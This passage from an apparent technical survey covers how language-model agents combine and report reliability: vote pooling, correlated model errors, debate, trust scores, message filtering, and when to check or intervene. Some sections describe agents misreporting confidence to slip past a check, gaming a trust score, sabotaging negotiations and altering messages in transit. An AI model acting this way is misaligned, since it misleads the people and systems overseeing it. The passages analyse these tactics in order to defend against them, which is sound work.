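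With a base rate of one half, reports of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 combine as follows:

| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Linear average | 0.77 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.79 |
| Extremized, *a* = 1.5 | 0.88 |
| Independent evidence, *a* = 3 | 0.98 |

The linear average is right if one agent looked at the correct booking, the delegator has no idea which agent did, and the others' reports are worthless. It is too cautious when the agents have separate evidence. If two independent agents from the earlier example both report 0.8, the average is 0.8, but the refund has gone through in 94% of such cases.

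Logarithmic pooling suits agents that saw the same evidence and whose log-odds differ only by random error, since averaging cancels the errors. However, one extreme report can dominate the result. Two reports of 0.9 and one of 0.0001 give 0.17, while their linear average is 0.60. Some language models often report complete certainty, and a report of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so an operator has to cap confidences before pooling.

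Extremizing works best when calibrated agents each hold part of the evidence. If the agents are already overconfident, it makes the estimate worse. An operator can choose the value of *a* that gives the best Brier score on labelled tasks. A value below 1 means that the pooled reports were too extreme. If the base rate isn't one half, the formula should push estimates away from the base rate rather than from one half.

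### The effective number of votes

Correlation between the agents' votes determines how much another vote adds. If *n* votes each have variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent votes has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

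Nine votes with a correlation of *r* = 0.5 count as 9/5 = 1.8 independent votes. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

The formula also gives the best extremizing factor, *a*, in one special case. Suppose the base rate is one half and, among tasks with the same outcome, the log-odds of equally well-informed, calibrated agents follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. Then *a* is exactly *n*_eff. Nine reports of 0.8 would combine to 0.92, compared with 0.999996 if they were independent.

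The true figure can be lower still, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. Suppose nine agents, each right 80% of the time, answer independently on half the tasks and all copy one agent on the other half. The correlation is again 0.5, but when all nine agree, they are right only 82% of the time, because most unanimous votes come from the tasks where the agents copied.

### How often language models make the same mistake

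Language models' errors are far from independent, even when different companies build the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 71 models on HELM, a collection of standard tests, and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Two HELM models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also tended to be more correlated. A delegator who picks the three most accurate models therefore gets more reliable votes, but the effective number of independent votes may be lower.

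*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at the 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, out of more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed, so unanimous "errors" can also be a sign of a bad answer key.

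When two models are both wrong, the share of cases where they give the same wrong answer can overstate the danger of relying on them, because it ignores how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the number of cases where both give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 questions, 12 of them in common, and give the same wrong answer on 9. They agree on 75% of the 12 questions both missed, but on only 32% of the 28 that at least one missed. On the other 68%, their answers differ, so comparing them would have revealed a problem.

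*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated several sources of correlation among 20 agents, made by combining four small open-weight models with five prompting styles. Agents with different models and prompts that never communicated had an estimated correlation of 0.35 between their successes. At that level, even an unlimited number of agents would count as fewer than three independent votes. Sharing a model added 0.10 to the correlation, while sharing a prompting style added only 0.01, so giving copies of one model different roles does little to make their votes independent.

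Letting agents communicate could add more than giving them the same model did. A chain, in which each agent sees all earlier answers before giving its own, added 0.18, and a debate added 0.12. A chain of agents with different models and prompts would count as fewer than two votes, however many agents it had.

### ReConcile's confidence-weighted vote

Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, used both discussion and confidence to combine answers from three models of the time: ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence from 0 to 1. It then sees the others' answers, explanations and confidences and may revise its own, for up to three rounds. The prompts also include examples of human explanations that had corrected another model's mistakes. The team's answer is the one with the greatest total weight:

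$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} f(c_i).$$

Chen and colleagues found that models' stated confidences were too uniformly high to use directly, so the function *f* spreads them out. A confidence of 1 gets a weight of 1, and one from 0.9 up to 1 gets 0.8. The weight is 0.5 for confidences from 0.8 to 0.9, 0.3 for those from 0.6 to 0.8, and 0.1 for those below 0.6. If two models each answer "no" with a confidence of 0.75 and the third answers "yes" with 0.95, "yes" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If the raw confidences were added instead, "no" would win by 1.50 to 0.95.

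ReConcile's hand-picked weights are close to scaled log-odds. If the log-odds are scaled so that a confidence of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.8, then 0.85 gets 0.47 and 0.70 gets 0.23. The main difference is at a confidence of 1, where the log-odds are infinite but ReConcile caps the weight.

On 100 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require combining several facts, the weighted vote was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a simple majority and 74.7% for always taking the most confident model's answer. The gain over a majority is about two questions, and Chen and colleagues chose their weights after comparing several sets on the same benchmark.

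Using different models mattered more than using their confidence. Accuracy fell to 72.2% with three copies of ChatGPT, but only to 77.7% when confidence was removed from both the discussion and the vote. Some of the larger drop probably came from losing Claude 2, which alone scored 73.7%, compared with 67.3% for ChatGPT.

### What discussion does to agreement

The weights affect the combined answer only when the models disagree. Chen and colleagues report that the models agreed on every question by the third round, but that 78.7% of their agreed answers were correct. Someone who treated the vote share as the probability of a correct answer would have expected 100%.

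*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) tested a panel of seven language-model judges. Each judge saw its peers' verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and after one round almost no disagreement remained. The researchers also replaced one judge's vote with a check based on running code. Before the discussion, this changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 cases, each time for the better. After one round, it changed none, because one dissenting vote could no longer tip the majority.

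It is less clear whether debate between agents improves their answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two theories with opposite conclusions. In a model by Hu and colleagues, agents treat each other's answers as evidence about a hidden concept they share, and debate can beat a majority vote. In a model by Choi and colleagues, agents shift toward the options their neighbours chose, and their belief in the right answer doesn't rise on average.

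Experiments that compare debate only with a single answer can't show whether debate itself helps, because debating agents also get to revise their answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate among copies of a model with a control in which each copy revised its own answer alone. On MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult questions, revising alone did at least as well as debate for all three models tested. ReConcile's gains came from debate among different models, so the two results are compatible.

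### Discounting agreement that came from peers

Huang and colleagues ran the same 20 agents with and without communication, so they could see how it changed individual votes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 32% of the agents that were right on their own became wrong when they communicated in a chain, and 9% of those that were wrong became right. Average accuracy barely changed because only about a fifth of the agents had been right to start with, but the new wrong votes looked just like independent ones.

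Vote share can also understate how likely an answer is to be right. If four of ten agents give one answer and the other six give six different answers, the vote share is 0.4, but the shared answer is probably right, since independent errors rarely coincide. Huang and colleagues found this pattern on school mathematics problems. Communication between agents doesn't always make vote shares more misleading. Across all five benchmarks, they were slightly better calibrated after a debate (an error of 0.146) than without communication (0.180).

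Their method, CAGE-CAL, estimates the probability that a panel's most popular answer is right. It doesn't reweight individual votes, so the answer itself stays the same. It has three steps:

- The operator runs the panel twice on the same question, once with communication and once without. The second run is the counterfactual, meaning what the agents would have answered on their own.
- For each run, a program builds a graph of the agents. Links record which agents saw each other's answers and how often they succeeded or failed together on the 20 most similar training questions. Groups connect agents with the same model, prompting style or answer.
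- A neural network, trained on labelled questions, turns each graph into a list of numbers. It uses both lists and the difference between them to estimate the probability that the panel is right.

The comparison below averages results over five benchmarks and five communication patterns. DiscoUQ, an earlier method, fits a formula to features of the agents' disagreement.

| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
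|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.180 | 0.728 |
| Vote share with Platt scaling | 0.082 | 0.728 |
| DiscoUQ | 0.071 | 0.735 |
| CAGE-CAL | 0.056 | 0.836 |

Platt scaling corrects most of the miscalibration with much less effort, so CAGE-CAL's main advantage is in ranking right answers above wrong ones. It still ranked answers well on communication patterns absent from its training data, with an AUROC of 0.822.

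However, the counterfactual run contributed little of this gain. A version that used only the graph of the communicating panel had an AUROC of 0.813. Adding the counterfactual run raised it to 0.819, a smaller change than the variation between repeated experiments. An operator could therefore skip that run and keep most of the benefit. The network's inputs also include a numerical summary of each answer and the name of the benchmark, so it may partly have learned which kinds of question are easy. That could help explain its largest gain over DiscoUQ, from an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.90 on BBH, a mixture of 23 kinds of reasoning task.

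### Composite trust scores

All the methods so far estimate the probability of a defined event, and outcome labels can show whether they are right. A composite trust score instead adds up several desirable qualities with weights that its designers choose. Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025), in *Agoran*, use one in a system where language-model agents negotiate shares of a mobile network's capacity. An optimizer generates a few possible allocations, each agent argues for one on behalf of a customer, and a mediator recommends a compromise. The trust score of each agent's decision is

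$$T=0.15\,S+0.85\,C .$$

*S*, called satisfaction, has three equal parts: whether the offer is among the valid ones, how well it serves the agent's goal, and whether it matches the mediator's recommendation. *C*, called coherence, is 80% factual accuracy, 10% logical consistency and 10% language quality. Multiplying the weights shows what makes up the total:

| What the rule checks | Share of the total |
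|---|---|
| Figures in the agent's explanation match the data | 68% |
| The explanation is logically consistent | 8.5% |
| It uses technical terms and varied language | 8.5% |
| The offer is valid | 5% |
| The offer serves the agent's goal | 5% |
| The offer matches the mediator's | 5% |

Neither part measures whether the agent made the right decision. An agent loses points for correctly rejecting a bad recommendation from the mediator and gains them for copying it. An explanation can be fluent and numerically accurate and still support a poor choice. An invalid offer, which the network may be unable to deliver, directly lowers the score by only 5%. If the offer also loses every point for the goal and the mediator, the agent can still score 85%.

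The factual check is the most useful part, but the agent can influence it by choosing what to say. The score is the average accuracy of the agent's figures minus a penalty for each substantial error. The average doesn't depend on the number of figures, but the penalties add up, so one figure that is 20% off gives a score of 0.7 and eight such figures give zero. An agent can therefore improve its score by stating fewer numbers. The consistency score has a similar loophole, since words such as "because" and "therefore" add a bonus that can offset the penalty for a contradiction.

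In tests that scored eight models from 0 to 5, a fine-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters had perfect satisfaction but the lowest trust score, 2.05, because its coherence was only 1.53. GPT-4.1 had the highest trust score, 4.83, with a satisfaction of 3.88. The ranking depends on the weights, and an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama would overtake GPT-4.1 if satisfaction counted for more than about 53% of the total. Human raters disagreed with part of the ranking. They rated the fine-tuned model's negotiations 3.1 out of 5, above those of the untuned models with 1 and 3 billion parameters (1.8 and 2.1), which both had higher trust scores.

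As with Princeton's average, a high total can hide a serious weakness in one part. A trust score of 4.83 doesn't mean that 97% of the agent's decisions were right. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues chose fixed rules so that people could inspect every part of the score, and an operator can keep that advantage by publishing the parts separately. The operator could also reject invalid offers outright and record whether the network met the terms of each accepted offer. Fitting the remaining weights to those outcomes would produce a probability that a delegator could test.

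## How one agent should report and use reliability when dealing with another

A reported probability of 0.95 is of little use to an agent receiving another agent's work unless the receiver knows what the number is a probability of, how often the sender's earlier outputs rated 0.95 were correct, and whether the sender has already used the evidence the receiver plans to check.

### What a reliability message should contain

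For the refund, a complete message could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | I sent $686 for booking R4815 to the card that paid for it, at 14:05 on October 6. |
| Probability | 0.93 |
| Event | The bank's records show a credit of $686 to that card by October 13. |
| Method | Self-reported confidence of 0.97, corrected by isotonic regression on 400 earlier refunds |
| Evidence | The payment tool's reply, with its transaction number |
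| Checked | The amount against the fare rules, and the booking number against the passenger's name |
| Not checked | The airline's database and the bank's records |
| Record | Of 120 earlier refunds with a corrected confidence of 0.90 to 0.95, 111 reached the card. The same model version handled all of them, and the airline's accounts department supplied the outcome labels. |

The claim and the event are separate because the money may not have arrived even if the agent sent it. Naming the event also makes the probability testable, since someone can check the bank's records on October 13 and add an outcome label to the record.

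The reported method and evidence help the receiver avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the receiver asks the same payment tool and gets the same reply, it learns nothing new, because the 0.93 already accounts for that reply. The bank's records would be new evidence. The list of unchecked items shows the receiver what is left to check.

The record of 111 successes in 120 cases is a success rate of 92.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 96%. The record is also the easiest field to fake, so it should come from whoever supplied the labels, or at least be signed by them.

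Records get harder to follow when agents delegate work. Suppose agent A hires B, and B hires C for part of the job. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report. Their example report gives a quality score of 0.87 but no outcome that would show whether the score was right. A also can't see C's work, so it most needs a record of how often C's work turned out to be good when B approved it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring.

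### What agent protocols carry today

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file with its name, provider, version, web address, login methods, accepted formats and a list of skills with examples. In version 0.3, from July 2025, the provider can sign the card. None of the standard fields is for a success rate, a calibration error or a link to a track record.

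A2A's task updates also have no standard way to report a probability of success. An agent can mark a task as completed, failed or rejected, or ask for more input, but "completed" is only the agent's own judgment. Messages and results can carry extra data, and operators can define extensions to the protocol, so two airlines could agree to exchange the fields in the table above. However, a third agent wouldn't be able to interpret them.

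The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to tools, lets a tool's description include hints about risk, such as whether the tool only reads data or may destroy it. Under the specification, clients should not rely on these hints unless they trust the server that supplies them.

### Attaching confidence to messages: DebUnc

Even an agent that receives a good confidence score may not use it. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) tested two ways of passing confidence between agents in a debate. Three copies of a small model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds, and a majority vote decided the result. After each round, a program estimated each agent's uncertainty from its token probabilities, usually as the average entropy of the tokens it wrote.

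One method shared the estimate by writing it into the next prompt as a number from 1 to 10. The program scaled the three agents' numbers to average 5, then rounded them and cut off extreme values. Three agents with equal uncertainty therefore each get a 5, whether they are all nearly certain or all guessing. The number ranks the agents within one debate, but the receiving agent can't use it as a probability.

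The other way changes how the model reads. When a language model writes a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which sets how much that token influences the next one. DebUnc multiplies the weights on agent *j*'s answer by *m_j*, the inverse of that agent's uncertainty, and then rescales them so that the answers together get as much attention as before:

$$w_i'=w_i\,m_j\cdot\frac{\sum_k w_k}{\sum_k w_k m_{j(k)}}$$

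The sums run over all tokens in the agents' answers, and *j*(*k*) is the agent that wrote token *k*. If three answers each have a total weight of 0.10, and their uncertainties are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, their new weights are 0.15, 0.075 and 0.075.

Yoffe and colleagues also tested a perfect uncertainty measure, which a program computed from the correct answers. These are the average accuracies, over five test sets for Mistral-7B and four for Llama-3-8B:

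| How agents learn of confidence | Mistral, real measure | Mistral, perfect measure | Llama, real measure | Llama, perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 53% | 53% | 63% | 63% |
| Number in the prompt | 54% | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Attention to other agents' answers | 54% | 64% | 63% | 73% |
| Attention to all answers | 55% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

With the real measure, the gains were at most two points. The measure ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.63, so it gave the agents little information to pass on. The columns for the perfect measure show how the two channels compare. When the prompt marked every right answer with a 10 and every wrong one with a 1, Mistral's accuracy rose by four points, while changing its attention raised accuracy by 14. These results don't predict what better estimates would achieve, since an agent that knows which answers are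 right has no need to debate.

Operators can change attention only in models whose internals they control, and the method also needs token probabilities. An airline dealing with another company's agent will usually have to rely on text. The airline should test whether its own agent takes the numbers into account, or compute the decision from them in ordinary code.

### Giving up a correct answer

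Receivers can also be too easily swayed. In Huang and colleagues' chains of agents, about a third of the agents that were right on their own became wrong after seeing earlier answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, a 2025 paper by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, found that debating models often switched from correct to incorrect answers in response to their peers' reasoning. Debate sometimes lowered accuracy even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones.

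It is less clear how much of this is due to confidence. Yoffe and colleagues argue that confident wrong answers mislead other agents, but their experiments don't isolate that effect. Agents in DebUnc responded only weakly to written confidence scores, which suggests that a fluent argument may matter more than a stated confidence of 0.95. In 2024, Amayuelas and colleagues placed an adversary in debates and likewise concluded that a model's persuasiveness was important to its influence.

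As a simple precaution, the receiver can record its own answer and probability before opening the other agent's message. If it then changes its answer, it can cite the evidence that led to the change, and anyone who later counts the agents' votes can discount those that were copied.

### Judging the message: A-Trust

A receiver can also try to detect bad messages from their content. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces A-Trust, which uses a model's attention to score messages on six qualities drawn from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, lack of bias, clarity and language quality.

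He and colleagues built a set of more than 20,000 messages, most of which violated exactly one of these qualities. They found that Llama-3.1-8B, the model that read the messages, assigned more attention to faulty messages than to sound ones, in a pattern that varied with the fault. A-Trust averages the attention for each of the model's 32 attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention in every layer. For each quality, a logistic regression turns the 32 averages into a probability that the message violates that quality. The system blocks a message if any of the six probabilities exceeds its threshold. When the score for factual accuracy is unclear, a second model with access to Google Search decides whether the message is accurate.

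The tests used groups of agents under four kinds of attack, which altered messages in transit or made an agent produce errors. A-Trust detected between 77% and 90% of the malicious messages. GPT-4o detected between 50% and 68% when asked to rate each message on the same qualities. A-Trust also flagged 7% to 10% of messages from tasks that the group solved correctly without an attack.

Such false alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are malicious, and the filter blocks 84% of those and 8% of the rest. It then blocks about eight malicious messages and 79 harmless ones, so about nine in ten blocked messages are harmless.

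Filtering reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. On physics questions, injected errors raised the error rate of a chain of four agents from 41.7% to 62.6%, and A-Trust brought it down to 47.1%. Without any attack, the filter made results slightly worse. He et al. report that this loss was under two percentage points, but their table shows losses of up to 4.1 points.

A-Trust also keeps a record for each agent. In one test, the system removed any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. This rule removed every attacker and no honest agents, but the attackers misbehaved persistently. At the rates above, an agent that lied in one out of four messages would have only about 27% of its messages flagged, so the rule would not remove it.

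Most of the six qualities concern how a message reads. "The refund has gone through" is clear, relevant and well written whether or not the passenger has the money, while an honest message could be blocked for its broken English. A-Trust is therefore better suited to spotting sabotage than to estimating the probability that a particular refund arrived.

### When to accept without checking

Once the receiver has its own probability *p* that the output is right, the decision depends on costs. Suppose an undetected error costs 100, and a check that catches every error costs 5. Accepting without a check has an expected cost of 100(1 − *p*), so it is cheaper than checking when

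$$100(1-p)<5,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>0.95 .$$

At the sample message's probability of 0.93, accepting would cost 7 on average and checking would cost 5, so the receiver should check the bank's records. At 0.98, accepting would cost only 2 on average, so the receiver should accept.

Real checks miss some errors. Let *L* be the cost of an error, *C* the cost of the check and *s* the share of errors it catches. After a check, the expected cost is *C* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)*L*, so the receiver should accept without checking when

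$$p>1-\frac{C}{sL}.$$

If the check catches 80% of errors, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.9375, and if it catches half, to 0.90. The receiver should accept more outputs unchecked when the check is worse, because a check that misses errors saves less money. One that caught fewer than 5% of errors would never be worth its cost of 5.

A weak check also makes a third option, giving the task to a person, more attractive. Suppose a person can do the task without error at a cost of 12. With a check that catches 80% of errors, checking costs 5 + 20(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 12 when *p* is below 0.65. The receiver should then accept the output when *p* is above 0.9375, check it when *p* is between 0.65 and 0.9375, and give the task to the person when *p* is below 0.65.

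These figures assume that fixing a caught error costs nothing and that the check never rejects correct outputs. If the check rejects 5% of correct outputs, and redoing each costs 20, the threshold for accepting unchecked falls further, to about 0.926.

An agent that knows the threshold has a reason to report a number just above it. Suppose it believes 0.90 but reports 0.96 to avoid the check. Its expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.06², or 0.0036, so even a small reward for avoiding the check could outweigh the penalty. The receiver can defend against this by applying the threshold to the observed success rate of earlier outputs for which the agent reported 0.96. To learn that rate, it has to keep checking a random sample of the outputs it would otherwise accept unchecked. Checking one in twenty adds an average of 0.25 per output.

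### When to adopt another agent's probability

Philosophers have asked under what conditions one party should take over another's probabilities. In 1988, Haim Gaifman proposed a definition of an expert. Let Pr_D be the delegator's probability, and let *c_A* be the agent's probability for a claim *A*. The delegator treats the agent as an expert on *A* if, for every value *x*,

$$\Pr\nolimits_D(A\mid c_A=x)=x .$$

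Gaifman's condition has the same form as the definition of calibration, but it concerns what the delegator believes rather than observed frequencies. A long, well-calibrated record on similar tasks is a good reason to hold that belief.

The condition needs care when the delegator knows something the agent doesn't. If the delegator has just heard that the bank's payment system is down, it shouldn't adopt a 0.93 the agent calculated before the failure. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished experts who have more information from those who are better at judging a given body of information. If the agent is the second kind, the delegator should adopt the probability the agent would give if it also knew about the failure. The delegator could get that probability by passing on the news and asking again.

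A deeper problem arises if the condition covers the agent's whole set of opinions and every claim, including claims about the agent itself. Suppose the agent is modest, meaning that it isn't certain what its own probabilities are, or whether they are the ones worth deferring to. Once the delegator learns exactly what the agent's probabilities are, it is certain of that fact, but the agent gives the same fact a probability below 1. Full deference would require the delegator to be both certain and uncertain of it.

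Adam Elga's New Rational Reflection principle is weaker and avoids this contradiction. Under it, the delegator adopts the probabilities that the agent would have after learning what its own opinions are. But agents that nobody should follow can satisfy this principle. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.1 that a refund has arrived whenever it has, and 0.9 whenever it hasn't. Anyone who knows this pattern, including the agent, can infer from the opinion 0.1 that the refund has arrived. The delegator and the informed agent then agree, so the principle is satisfied, even though a delegator who acted on the agent's actual probabilities would be badly misled.

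In "Deference Done Better" (2021), Kevin Dorst, Benjamin Levinstein, Bernhard Salow, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson proposed a condition between the two. For a single claim, it requires that for every threshold *t*,

$$\Pr\nolimits_D(A\mid c_A\ge t)\ge t\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\nolimits_D(A\mid c_A\le t)\le t .$$

The full version, Total Trust, applies the same idea to estimates of any quantity. It provably holds exactly when the delegator would rather base any decision on the agent's opinions than on its own. Equivalently, the delegator expects the agent's estimates to be more accurate than its own.

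The agent that gives 0.9 to missing refunds fails the new condition, because none of the refunds with a probability of at least 0.9 have arrived. Agent B, from the ten-task example at the start, passes even though it violates Gaifman's condition. It reported 0.95 on seven successes and 0.35 on three failures, and Gaifman's condition requires 95% of the first group to succeed, although all of it did. A delegator that knows only the overall success rate of 0.70 never does worse by following B's numbers, and it does better for any threshold between 0.35 and 0.95. An agent that reports 0.95 and is right 80% of the time fails the new condition.

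The inequality also matches the decision a receiver has to make. To accept outputs reported at 0.95 or more without a check, the receiver needs at least 95% of them to be right, but it doesn't need the agent to be calibrated at every value. A delegator can test the 95% requirement from a track record, though only for one kind of task at a time. No refund agent could come close to establishing Total Trust over every possible decision.

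### Why equal risk can call for different actions

The threshold calculation compared accepting a finished output with checking it. While an agent is still working, a delegator may also be able to correct it, replace it or stop it. Lin and colleagues illustrate why the delegator can't choose among these options by risk alone. Opening the wrong file is easy to undo, but an email sent to the wrong person can't be recalled.

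Suppose each action has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a check costs 5. Closing the wrong file costs 1, so a check saves 0.1 on average and loses 4.9 overall. The misdirected email costs 100, so a check saves 10 and gains 5 overall. The quantity behind this comparison is the intervention advantage, the expected utility *U* of intervening minus that of letting the agent continue, given the history *h* so far:

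$$\tau(h)=E[U\mid\text{intervene},h]-E[U\mid\text{continue},h].$$

Two runs with the same risk of failure can also call for different actions. If each is 82% likely to fail but a stronger agent could rescue only one, the delegator should hand over that run and stop the other.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that this happened often on ALFWorld's household tasks. They replayed runs by two small models to a chosen point, then tried three actions from the same state: continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Among runs with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. No cutoff on the risk score could separate these two groups, because they were mixed together across the whole scale.

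Zhang and colleagues measured each rule's regret, the average utility lost compared with the best of the three actions. A predictor trained on whether the agent would fail had a regret of 0.51. The same kind of predictor, with the same inputs and decision rule, had a regret of 0.09 when trained on how much utility a handover would bring. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret unchanged, because the scaling doesn't change which runs share a score.

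In another set of tests, taken mostly from the middle of runs, intervening based on predicted failure had a regret of 0.286, slightly worse than intervening every time (0.263). A rule trained on the results of interventions had a regret of 0.088.

Those tests used an ideal expert. When GPT-5.4 took over instead, on 300 new tasks, the rule trained on interventions handed over 35% of runs and succeeded on 45%, while the rule based on failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions. The method also requires an environment that can restart from the same state. This is easy in a simulated kitchen but impossible in a live booking system that handles passengers' money, so an airline would need a test copy.

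Operators who can't replay runs can at least measure whether intervening helps on average. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) uses three rates: *f*, the share of runs that fail without intervention; *r*, the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues; and *d*, the share of successful runs that it ruins. Intervening raises the success rate only if *fr* > (1 − *f*)*d*, or

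$$f>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

If interventions rescue 30% of failing runs (*r*) and ruin 10% of good ones (*d*), they help only an agent that fails more than 25% of the time. The paper recommends a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without interventions. A good agent that fails 20% of the time would produce only 10 to 20 failures in that pilot, so the estimate of *r* would be rough. If *d* is larger than *r*, the paper recommends letting the agent finish two attempts and choosing the better one.

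### Graduated authority

A delegator can also limit damage in advance by restricting what the agent may do. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which an agent's permissions depend on how far others trust it. An agent that others trust little has a cap on the value of its transactions and mandatory oversight, while one with a high reputation works with little interference.

The cost threshold gives one way to set such a cap. If a perfect check costs $5 and the chance of success is *p*, accepting an output unchecked makes sense only when an error would cost less than $5/(1 − *p*). The agent with 18 successes in 20 has a forecast of 0.864, so its cap is about $37. With 180 successes in 200, the cap is about $48. Accepting a $686 refund unchecked requires a forecast above 0.9927. Starting from a uniform prior, an agent needs at least 136 refunds without a failure to reach that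 forecast.

The cap has to be per period as well as per transaction, or a dishonest agent could take $37 many times.

Tomašev and colleagues would also make permissions depend on the task. For routine, easily undone work, an agent whose reputation exceeds a threshold could keep standing permissions. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, it would get access only for a single task, sometimes with a person's approval. An agent that hires another could pass on only the permissions needed for that part of the work. If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped or a monitor detected suspicious behavior, the system would cancel its permissions all along the chain of delegation.

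With automatic cancellation, someone who can lower a rival's score with false ratings could shut the rival down in the middle of its work. On ERC-8004's registry, a single extreme rating could have wiped out the most-rated agent's average. A safer design would stop assigning new high-value tasks when a score drops, and cancel work in progress only if someone has confirmed a failure. Graduated authority is a design proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues don't report how well it works in practice.

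### When knowing whom to trust wasn't enough

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make better decisions when they have accurate trust scores. Five agents negotiated a project over five issues, such as budget and location, each with four options. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, so the four honest agents could pass one without the fifth, and every game contained at least seven deals that met all their minimum requirements.

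The same agents played 20 games in a row. After each game, every agent scored how much it trusted the others, using either the beta reputation system, a fixed list of behaviors, or its own criteria. Only these scores carried over to the next game. In the main setting, by the fifth game, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82.5% of cases.

Some honest agents were hard bargainers, instructed to hold out for more than their minimum. The main setting had two of them, and another had one. Here are the shares of games that ended in a deal, with ranges across the three scoring methods:

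| What the honest agents received | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one | Gemini, two | Gemini, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 36.5% |
| Trust scores only | 41.0–46.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 43.0–48.5% |
| Trust scores and advice on using them | 50.5–53.5% | 58.0–68.5% | 45.0–50.5% | 42.5–52.5% |
| Random scores and the same advice | 46.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |

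Trust scores alone never clearly improved the results. When Grok 4.1 Fast also received advice on how to use the scores in proposing and voting, its deal rate was up to 23 points higher than without scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash formed the most accurate scores but gained less.

Sarker and colleagues call the lost deals the trust-agreement gap, the difference between how often agents agree and how often they could if they made the best use of the same scores. To measure part of it, they gave Grok agents the advice together with the scores that agents without advice had formed. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5–45.0% to 61.5–66.0%. The scores hadn't changed, so the gain came from using them differently.

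The agents' private reasoning shows what went wrong. In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores in the main setting, and up to 48% of Grok's, an honest agent proposed a deal that every honest agent could accept, but one hard bargainer and the saboteur voted against it. A deal could pass with one rejection but not two. A hard bargainer that expected the saboteur to vote no should have concluded that its own vote would decide the result, but it did so in only 0.8% of cases. Some hard bargainers held out for a better offer even though they trusted the proposer.

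The advice made Grok's hard bargainers more likely to accept such deals, and those that accepted more often explained that the saboteur would keep blocking. Gemini ignored or set aside its trust scores in at least 74% of the votes where a hard bargainer made a deal fail. The experiment had only one saboteur per game, and the detailed results cover two inexpensive models. Sarker and colleagues excluded the other models because they either agreed almost every time without trust scores or often accepted deals below their own minimum.

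## Telling human users how far to rely on an agent

Sarker and colleagues' agents often had accurate trust scores but used them poorly. People can do the same. An airline employee who reads that there is a 93% chance a refund has arrived may treat its arrival as certain, or may distrust the figure because it came from a machine.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the aim as appropriate reliance, where a person accepts the agent's output when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong, instead of trusting or distrusting the whole system. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. The person rarely knows in advance which outputs are wrong, so a good display has to help them decide which ones to check.

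### How studies measure reliance

Researchers show participants outputs whose correctness they already know and record which ones the participants accept. Then

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}},\qquad \text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{right outputs rejected}}{\text{all right outputs}}.$$

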